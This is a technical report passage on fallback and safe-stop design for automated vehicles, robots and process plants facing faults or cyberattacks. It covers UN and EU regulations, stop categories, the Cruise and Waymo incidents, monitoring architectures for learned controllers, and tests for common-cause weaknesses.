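UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive while a person in the driver's seat does something else. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the system must manage all situations, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. It must also be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. This stop is the minimal risk manoeuvre, and it follows a fixed sequence:

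1. The system issues a transition demand, a warning that the driver must take over. Any film or game on the car's own displays stops.
2. The system keeps driving. If the driver does not react, it makes the warning more insistent within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the manoeuvre begins, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it begins at once.
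4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally in its own lane and at no more than 4 m/s².

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds before the manoeuvre and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The system has to drive for more than half a kilometre, over about 19 seconds, after requesting a takeover. At 60 km/h, the figures are about 200 metres and 14 seconds.

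A handover therefore suits problems that develop slowly, such as approaching the end of the road on which the system may drive. It is much less suitable when an intruder may control the driving computer, because that computer would keep driving for at least another 10 seconds. The intruder may also have falsified part of the display, and a driver who has just looked up from a film wouldn't know which part.

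### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

A driverless vehicle has nobody to hand over to, so where it stops matters more. Stopping in the lane from 20 m/s requires braking and lane-keeping for about 5 seconds. Pulling over leaves the vehicle in a safer place but requires more equipment to work for longer. The vehicle also needs a clear view to the side and rear. If the lane change takes 6 seconds at constant speed, the vehicle travels 120 metres before it starts to brake and needs 170 metres and 11 seconds in all.

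China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, makes this trade-off explicit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 vehicle must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. For Level 4, the standard also includes a "safe area", and the choice again depends on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

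The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles leave more to the manufacturer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, given the surrounding traffic and the road. It must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must account for their remaining performance.

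Braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle stops from 30 km/h in 8.7 metres and 2.1 seconds. Where no specific traffic rules apply, the regulation limits vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers to a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s². At that rate, the same stop takes 14.5 metres and 3.5 seconds. Emergencies can justify exceeding the limit, so the designers may want a gentle stop for an alarm that may be false and a hard stop for a person in the road.

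The European Commission also provides for people to help without driving:

- Passengers must have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre.
- An operator on board or at a remote site may start one too, if the manufacturer's safety concept includes such an operator.
- Once the vehicle is standing still, that operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The automated system still does the driving.

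The regulation requires the manoeuvre mainly when a failure prevents the system from driving or when the vehicle reaches the limits of its permitted operating conditions, for example in heavy rain. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and perform the manoeuvre. If a fault does not significantly reduce performance, a safe response such as a lower top speed is enough.

This list does not include suspected attacks. Altered software could count as a fault, since the regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure, but a printed pattern causes no such condition in the vehicle. The manufacturer therefore has to decide that a warning from a security monitor will trigger the manoeuvre.

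For automated parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a requirement that the vehicle go directly to the minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. The amendment also prevents a needless stop when the vehicle only seems to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error. It may continue as soon as it has confirmed where it is. These vehicles drive at no more than 30 km/h, so they travel at most about 8 metres for each second they wait for the confirmation.

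### The mitigated risk condition of UN Regulation No. 185

The UN's vehicle forum approved UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to enter into force in about a month, but the legal notice gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation is therefore not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will take effect only if no more than one fifth of the countries object.

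The regulation calls the stopped state a mitigated risk condition. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Much of the detail of a fallback will therefore be in each manufacturer's own documents. An amendment to the parallel global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in an annex table that also names fallback to a mitigated risk condition.

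The regulation covers two kinds of driving feature. ADSF-1 features can hand over to a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who must be ready to drive, while ADSF-2 features do not need one. SAE, an engineering society, objected to draft guidance that allowed ADSF-2 features a lower standard for the stop. In its proposal, SAE states that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operating conditions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). According to an April 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the working group had not fully explored how the two kinds' fallbacks would differ, and experts recommended leaving an explanation of the differences out of the guidance until the next phase of work.

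In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions about the mitigated risk condition. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, these concern its definition, the risk assessment, deactivating the driving feature, and the obligations after the stop. The paper lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operating conditions and failed handovers as reasons for such a stop.

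Each subject affects how a manufacturer would handle an attack. The shuttle illustrates why:

- **Definition.** If a standstill anywhere qualifies, a shuttle that stops on a level crossing has met the requirement.
- **Risk assessment.** Stopping at once is best if an intruder has the steering, but driving another 100 metres may be best if a camera has failed in a tunnel. Someone has to decide how the vehicle weighs the two.
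- **Deactivation.** If the driving feature switches itself off at standstill, another part must hold the brakes and keep the hazard lights on.
- **Obligations afterwards.** The vehicle may still have to record data and warn other traffic, so its safe state cannot simply be "everything off".

Canada proposed a partial answer to the first question a week later. The proposal would replace the term "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and give three examples: in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking spot. The system would have to select one of these conditions as well as try to reach it. This would make the choice visible in the design, but the examples include "stopped in lane" without criteria for when that is good enough.

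Proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council cover the handover of control to a person. An ADSF-1 feature would have to go to a mitigated risk condition if too little time remained for the person to take over. During a handover, the system would gradually reduce its control and could increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe. The person would also have to be physically able to reach the controls.

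Checking that the fallback user is ready to take over is harder than requiring it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supports checking that the user is "awake" and "correctly seated", but wants clearer definitions of both. It also notes that driver monitoring works less well in some lighting conditions and with some eyewear. Driver monitoring is itself perception software, so its errors can also cause a handover to fail.

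The working group responsible for these questions plans to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, so manufacturers will design the first vehicles under the regulation without its answers.

### Remote termination

A fleet operator that suspects an attack on many vehicles at once needs a fallback it can order from a distance. In a paper of October 2026 summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom divides remote support into four kinds:

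| Kind | What happens | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Someone disables the automated driving features until further notice | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped |
| Remote fleet management | Staff observe the vehicles | The automated system |
| Remote assistance | Staff give the vehicle information | The automated system |
| Remote driving | A person steers and brakes over a network | The remote person |

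The regulation defines only the first of these terms. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references to remote functions in the draft and asks the UN group to define the other terms. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes two further terms, remote intervention and remote interaction, as meaning the same thing, support for a system that keeps performing the whole driving task.

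Remote termination suits the earlier example of a suspected attack on one shuttle while 40 others carry passengers. The UK paper on mitigated risk conditions treats remote termination as a reason for such a stop, so a moving vehicle should come to rest properly before its driving features switch off. The order travels over a radio link, so a shuttle in an underpass may not receive it. The UK has suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when the remote support it expects is missing. Until those exist, it is sensible to give every vehicle its own fallback and treat the remote order as an addition, especially because an attacker could block or misuse the link.

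### Stop categories for robots and machinery

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The number rises with the amount of function that survives.

| Category | Power to the motors | Robot arm carrying a part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Removed immediately | Mechanical brakes clamp, and the arm may swing off its path |
| 1 | Kept until the machine has stopped, then removed | The arm brakes along its path, and the mechanical brakes then hold it |
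| 2 | Kept on after the stop | The motors hold the arm still, ready to continue |

An emergency stop, which a person triggers with the red button, must be category 0 or 1. A protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain or laser scanner triggers, can also be category 2 if a safety function monitors the standstill. If the arm moves during the standstill, the safety function removes the power.

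Category 0 needs no software, so it is the natural choice when an intruder may have changed the robot's program. However, it puts more stress on the machine and can take the arm through space it would otherwise have avoided. Category 1 is gentler but relies on the motor controller to brake, so designers normally add a timer that cuts the power if the arm has not stopped within, say, half a second. A compromised controller can then delay the stop by at most that long.

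In 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The new edition includes the guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace that ISO had published separately as ISO/TS 15066. It also states the functional safety requirements more explicitly and addresses cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety.

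One method from that guidance is speed and separation monitoring. The robot works at full speed when nobody is near, slows down as a person approaches, and makes a protective stop before the person can reach it. This method combines the mildest mode in the first table with a controlled stop in a single safety function.

### The separation distance for a robot

ISO 13855 gives the distance at which a safeguard must detect a person. In its familiar form, the formula is:

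S = K·T + C

K is the speed of the approaching person, T the total time from detection to standstill, and C an allowance for how far the person can reach before the sensor reacts. For somebody walking, K is 1.6 m/s. For a laser scanner that looks along the floor at a height of 0.3 metres, C is 1.2 − 0.4·0.3 = 1.08 metres, because a person can lean over the beam. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop, then T = 0.5 s and:

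S = 1.6·0.5 + 1.08 = 1.88 m

This assumes that the robot itself doesn't come closer. With an arm moving towards the person at 1 m/s, the distance must also include 0.1 metres of travel before braking starts and 0.2 metres while it slows down. An allowance of 0.1 metres for measurement error brings the total to about 2.3 metres. The safe set has the same form as the car's:

h = d − K·T − (robot's travel) − C − (measurement error) ≥ 0

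A second of detection delay would add 1.6 metres to the clearance a stationary robot arm needs, compared with 20 metres for a vehicle on the road. If a learned person detector takes 0.3 seconds longer than the laser scanner, the arm needs another 0.48 metres, which factories usually have room for. Designers of robot cells can therefore use slower and more careful checks than car designers can, and have less reason to let a learned component decide when to stop.

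### Why a walking robot may fall when power is cut

A robot arm bolted to the floor has joint brakes that hold it up without power. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so if a category 0 stop removes the power, its joints give way and it collapses.

A 35 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground would drop in about 0.4 seconds if its joints offered no resistance, and would release about 240 joules. It can hit a person standing beside it, or a child much shorter than itself. Joint brakes don't prevent the fall, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride tips over as a rigid object.

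The alternative resembles a category 1 stop. The robot puts both feet down, kneels or sits, and only then loses power. Boston Dynamics offers both options on its four-legged robot Spot. One emergency stop cuts power to the motors at once, and another makes the robot settle on the ground first. Settling takes longer and requires a working balance controller. On a robot such as the Unitree G1, that controller may run on the computer an intruder has taken over.

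Existing machinery standards assume that removing power makes a machine safer, so they are a poor fit for robots that have to balance actively. ISO has started a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots of this kind. In the meantime, an operator can at least keep people further away than the robot's height, so that even an immediate loss of power injures nobody.

### Trips, manual operation and islanding in plants

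A process plant's last automatic fallback is a trip. The safety instrumented system compares a measurement with a fixed limit, such as 180 °C in a reactor, and shuts valves or stops pumps when the measurement exceeds it. Most such systems also trip when they lose power, so a cut cable has the same effect as exceeding the limit.

A trip does not have to stop everything. In a reactor whose contents produce their own heat, a trip can safely close the feed valve but must leave the cooling pumps running. The cooling has to be fail-operational, like the steering of a moving car, and usually has a backup power supply. Engineers therefore define a trip as a list of what closes, what opens and what must keep running.

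Operators can also take over before a trip becomes necessary by switching a controller from automatic to manual and setting the valve position themselves. In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies through the companies' own control systems, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Staff restored supply within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro switched parts of its production to manual operation after a ransomware attack in 2019.

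Manual operation depends on skills and instruments that automation tends to displace. Even careful operators will make the wrong corrections if they see only the values on a screen that an intruder controls. A gauge mounted directly on the pipe gives them an independent reading. If a neural network has been adjusting 200 of a plant's settings every minute, two operators can't do the same by hand, so the plant needs a simpler set of fixed settings with a lower output.

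In islanding, the plant disconnects its control network from the office network, the internet and its suppliers, and keeps producing. (Electrical engineers use the same word for a power grid that separates from its neighbours.) This cuts off remote attackers but does nothing about malware already inside. It also cuts off remote maintenance and any model that runs in a data centre. A plant that gets its furnace settings from such a model must be able to switch immediately to a conventional controller, with settings engineers have already tested. Islanding is a useful fallback only if staff have tried it, because losing the connection to a forgotten licence server or time signal can stop the plant.

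### Putting a conventional layer around a learned controller

Each of these fallbacks needs something to trigger it and something to carry it out. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, whose contents the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, treats this as a question of architecture. It covers detection mechanisms (10.2.2), a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits (10.2.3) and redundancy with diverse components (10.2.4). Engineers use three main designs.

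**Switching to a simple backup.** Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. The advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the decision module switches early enough for the simple controller to recover.

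The safe set determines how early the decision module must switch to the backup. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² after a 1-second delay needs 70 metres to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks. The module must therefore switch with at least 72 metres left, whatever the neural network proposes. The shuttle's radar brake would be a backup of this kind, but only if the camera could not cancel it.

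**Limiting the output.** A safety envelope leaves the learned controller in charge and restricts what it can command. One common rule allows the margin h to shrink by no more than a fixed share α of its current value per second. As the car approaches a stationary obstacle, h falls by v each second, and an acceleration u reduces it by a further (t + v/a)·u. The rule then becomes:

u ≤ (α·h − v) / (t + v/a)

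The table uses the same car and α = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 60 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 110 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 90 m | 20 m | −1.7 m/s² |
| 70 m | 0 | −3.3 m/s² |

At 110 metres the learned controller may hold its speed but not increase it, and at 90 metres it must already brake gently. The Simplex design would do nothing until about 72 metres and then brake fully. The envelope is smoother and still lets the network make its own decisions, but it acts earlier and more often. It also works only for limits that engineers can write as a formula, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance. A rule like "do not confuse the cyclist behind you" is hard to write that way.

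**Voting among diverse models.** Several models with different designs and training data judge the same scene. The table assumes three detectors whose errors are independent. Each misses a person once in 1,000 cases and reports a person who isn't there once in 1,000 cases.

| The vehicle brakes if | Missed people | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector reports a person | 10⁻⁹ | 3×10⁻³ |
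| At least two do | 3×10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| All three do | 3×10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

The assumption that the detectors fail independently is weak. If only a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects all three, the first two rows both rise to about 10⁻⁴ missed people, and voting reduces misses by a factor of ten instead of several hundred or a million. An attack makes shared misses even more likely. Voting also works better for yes-or-no questions than for choosing paths. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average of the two paths leads straight into it.

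Switching and limiting give stronger guarantees than voting because they do not require any model to be right. They still need trustworthy measurements of d and v, and a computer that the learned component's software cannot alter.

### Real interventions and needless ones

Some of the clearest evidence from real machines comes from conventional systems that supervise human operators. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by staying out of the pilot's way and then avoiding the collision. The system therefore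 waits until almost the last moment when the aircraft can still recover.

The same wish to avoid needless interventions contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber had programmed its system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. In these simulations, the car avoided the woman 17 times and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

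This is good evidence for keeping a separate, conventional brake alongside a machine-learning driving system, though it comes from a simulation of one crash by the brake's manufacturer. The simulation doesn't show how many needless stops the same brake would cause in a year of city driving. Complaints show that such stops matter. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator began investigating some 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 reports of sudden braking for no apparent reason. The reports don't provide a rate, because many drivers never complain and nobody counted the correct interventions.

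Learned monitors currently raise far too many false alarms to be allowed to trigger a full stop. The lidar monitor tested by Yatbaz and colleagues raised false alarms on 24% of good frames at its less sensitive setting. The recordings have two labelled frames a second, so a vehicle that stopped for each alarm would stop about once every two seconds of trouble-free driving.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback it triggers. If the shuttle responds by driving at 15 km/h for 10 seconds, it loses about 5 seconds, so 20 false alarms a day delay it by less than two minutes. If it stops and waits three minutes for a remote operator, the same 20 alarms add up to an hour's delay and leave it standing in traffic each time. Designers can therefore let a sensitive but unreliable monitor reduce the speed, and reserve the full stop for a signal that is rarely wrong, such as a radar echo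 at close range.

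## When is the fallback itself a hazard or a target?

Engineers usually plan a full stop for one machine with one accidental fault. They assume that stopping is safe, that other machines keep running and that the fallback still works. Robotaxi incidents have contradicted all three assumptions without any known attacker, so a full stop may not be the cautious choice when nobody knows what is wrong.

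### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach its safe state. This was not a cyber incident. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the US road safety regulator's settlement with Cruise, a hit-and-run driver in the next lane struck the pedestrian and threw her into the car's path. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

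*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software takes this for a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
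| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | A slipping wheel triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman points to functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448. The car had a suitable fallback but used another one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software selects a response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car sometimes stays where it is and often pulls over. Cruise later explained that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it mistook the collision for a side impact. A map error contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. If its wheel had not slipped, it might have continued for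 up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary in this crash. Koopman goes further and argues that a vehicle should know where all vulnerable road users are, including any under the vehicle, before it moves again, and that after a collision it should wait briefly for remote staff. The remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that clears the lane so quickly.

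The term "minimal risk condition" can hide this problem because, as Koopman notes, the state it describes need not be the one with the least risk. In an April 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out a similar weakness in UN Regulation No. 185, which does not require manufacturers to report a completed stop in an unsafe location or conflicts during the manoeuvre. Other reporting duties may still apply.

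### When a whole fleet stops

Waiting for a person would have helped in the Cruise crash, but it contributed to a traffic jam on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that the cars wait until they get an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

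SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This figure probably counts stoppages rather than vehicles, since Waymo reported only 829 vehicles in the affected area. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The true effect may be larger, since SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the regulator that the city's records cannot show its full extent.

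Some invented figures show how quickly such a system jams. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. Those 200 requests an hour keep three or four people busy, so a staff of ten is more than enough. Now suppose that in a blackout each car needs help after every 15 minutes of driving. Ten people can answer 600 requests an hour, which keeps only about 150 cars moving at any moment (600 × ¼ hour). The other 650 are stopped, and each waits about 65 minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff would still leave a wait of 25 minutes.

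Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings sees the outage as a reason to regulate how operators use remote assistance. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces requests for remote assistance, but it also removes a human check on those crossings.

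In Wuhan, the trigger was apparently a server or network failure. Cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stalling on the city's roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) counted at least 100. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out in heavy traffic, and a few reportedly stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

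凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) ("Apollo Go in Wuhan, a hundred days after the breakdown") reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. Several drivers then ran into the back of stopped cars. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) ("Users can call Apollo Go cars in parts of Wuhan, four months after the shutdown") reports that service resumed in some outlying districts in August, but that Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the reported cause.

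A safe state can also end when the battery runs out. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic, and some lost battery power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A stopped car needs power for its hazard lights and radio, so designers have to decide how long the safe state must last.

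Regulators have started to react. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for robotaxis, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes federal pressure over the same problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is also collecting comments until July 2027 for voluntary guidance that may cover remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

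### Why triggering the stop can be enough

If the reported cause in Wuhan is right, an attacker could block a city's roads without taking over any cars, by cutting their connection to the servers. The attacker could do this by flooding the servers with network traffic or jamming the radio link. Overloading the remote staff would also work, for example by placing confusing signs at busy junctions so that every passing car requests help.

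Ordinary safety analysis can easily miss this because a HARA usually considers one vehicle, and a single shuttle stopped in the road is mostly a nuisance. If the operator's 41 shuttles stopped independently, they would almost never all be stopped at once, but one server failure can stop them all and block every route to a hospital. The security team should therefore rate the impact of a lost connection as that of the whole fleet stopping, not of one shuttle running late.

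Each added rule that stops the system when in doubt gives an attacker another way to force a stop. This is another reason to let unreliable monitors reduce speed instead of triggering a full stop.

### How to find weaknesses that a fallback shares

The Cruise car's software selected the fallback using the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian. According to Koopman, the software assessed the impact using tracking data from just before it, when the car's body largely hid her from the lidar. A wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

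Vehicles can also share networks and staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Industry sources in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* speculated that some cars therefore could not reach remote staff when they needed them. Waymo itself attributes the problem to the backlog, which also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. In Wuhan, one passenger told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that calls from the car's screen hung up automatically.

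Testing each part separately will not reveal such links. Engineers can instead list everything that normal operation needs, including power, maps, clocks, signing keys and people, and make a second list for the fallback. Anything on both lists is a candidate for a common cause failure, which already dominated the two-valve calculation at a β of 0.05. They can then attack each shared item in a test:

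| Shared item | What can fail together | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The detector misses a person, and so does the manoeuvre that pulls over | Deceive one sensor, then trigger the fallback |
| Driving computer | An intruder controls the steering and also the stop | Give testers full control of the computer and see if they can prevent the stop |
| Network | The shuttle stops and cannot call for help | Disconnect it at full speed, in a tunnel and during a stop |
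| Remote staff | All shuttles need an answer at once | Simulate requests from the whole fleet |
| Update server | One false update alters both the detector and the radar brake | Give testers the server's access rights and see how much they can change |
| Remote-stop command | An intruder stops every shuttle or blocks a genuine order | Send forged and repeated orders, then jam the link |

These tests find only dependencies that somebody has listed. Real outages can reveal others, so an operator should examine outages even when nobody was hurt.

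Remote termination needs protection at least as strong as that of the driving function, because an attacker could stop every shuttle with a false order or keep a compromised one driving by blocking a genuine order. Each order needs a digital signature to show who issued it, and a time or serial number so that shuttles can reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The operator can require two people to approve an order to the whole fleet. The signing keys should not be on the update server, since an intruder there is one of the reasons the operator might need to terminate. An order to cancel a termination needs the same protection, or an intruder could put the shuttles back on the road.

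### Failing safe or failing secure

When the power fails, a fail-safe electric door lock opens so that people can escape a fire, but a burglar can then get in by cutting the power. A fail-secure lock stays shut and may trap people inside. The usual solution is a door that stays locked from the outside, with a mechanical bar that opens it from the inside without power. This works because the burglar is outside and the people escaping are inside. It does not help firefighters who need to get in, and it is unsuitable for a prison, where the door must also keep people in.

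Stop commands create the same conflict. If a robot cell's controller accepts only signed commands and the operator's panel has an expired certificate, the controller may reject a genuine stop while the arm is pressing someone against a fence. But if it accepts unsigned commands, anyone on the network can stop the robot, as was possible with the Vision 60 robot dog.

Engineers usually resolve this by making the machine easy to stop and hard to restart. A red button wired to the motor's power supply needs no password, because only someone standing beside the machine can press it. Stop commands sent over a network need authentication, as do restarts and changes to safety limits. If the authenticated link fails, the controller starts a local stop.

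This solution assumes that a needless stop does little harm. If ignoring a genuine stop command would do 1,000 times as much harm as obeying a false one, obeying unsigned commands does less harm on average as long as more than about one in 1,000 is genuine. That might justify obeying them for a single robot arm. For a fleet of shuttles, a false stop can block ambulances, and an attacker can send as many false commands as they like. A compromise is to let an unsigned command slow the vehicle but not stop it.

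### What the countermeasures cost

**Separate hardware** prevents an intruder in the driving computer from reaching the brake. However, the manufacturer has to fit a second sensor, processor and power supply in every vehicle, and a simple radar brake will cause some needless stops. Repairs also take longer if the brake controller accepts no over-the-air updates, because a technician has to visit each vehicle. A recall of 950 vehicles, at half an hour each, would take 475 hours of work.

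**A local stop** needs no network, so a lost connection does not have to leave the vehicle in the middle of the road. According to 凤凰网科技, the final draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires automated vehicles to cope on their own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A shuttle could continue at 15 km/h for two minutes, which gives it 500 metres to find a safe place, but the operator may be unable to see it or order it to stop during that time.

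**A staged fleet stop** keeps the roads clearer. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. Waymo also reduced its fleet before a storm in November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down.

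Stopping vehicles in stages is riskier during an attack. If 41 shuttles stop in four groups at five-minute intervals, the shuttles in the later groups drive for a combined 315 minutes longer than if all had stopped at once. That extra driving is acceptable when the control room is overloaded, but not when an intruder may control the steering. A sensible compromise is to immediately stop any shuttle that shows signs of tampering and stop the others in stages.

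### Formal verification of the small conventional layer

All these designs depend on a small piece of conventional software that decides when to brake. Tests can cover only some of its possible inputs. In formal verification, engineers state a property mathematically and prove that the program has it for every input the proof covers. A second program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof.

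This used to be too expensive for most companies. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, take eight times as many lines of code as the compiler itself. AI models now write such proofs. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), their mistakes matter little because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

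In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. The monitor that switches the shuttle to its backup could be much smaller than many of these libraries, so the effort required is becoming a weaker reason not to verify it.

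The proofs cover only the properties that someone has specified. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover longer inputs or show that the programs calculate the right answer. A braking monitor would need further proofs that it gives the right command in time. None of these proofs would protect it from a broken processor or a stolen signing key.

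Even a complete proof of the monitor's program might not prevent a crash if its measurements are wrong. Suppose engineers prove that the monitor always brakes when the margin h = d − v·t − v²/(2a) falls below zero. On ice, the wheels can lock while the shuttle is still sliding, so a wheel sensor reads v = 0. The formula then gives h = d, which stays positive until the shuttle reaches the obstacle, so the shuttle crashes even though the program behaves as proved.

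## Who decides what during an incident, and when may the system return to service?

A fallback can stop a shuttle before anyone knows what is wrong, but people have to decide whether the shuttle may drive again. The security team usually knows more about the intruder, while the safety team knows more about what the shuttle needs to brake in time. The standards leave each company to choose which team decides, and ISO/SAE 21434 contains little guidance on managing an incident.

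### What ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out

Grimm and colleagues compared ISO/SAE 21434 with two guides to incident response in ordinary IT. One is the 2012 edition of the guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the other is a 2004 report from Carnegie Mellon University. They found several gaps in the vehicle standard:

- A company can start incident response only from within vulnerability management.
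- Triage filters out irrelevant information but does not rank what remains by urgency.
- The response runs once, although IT teams often need several rounds to contain an attack, remove it and recover.
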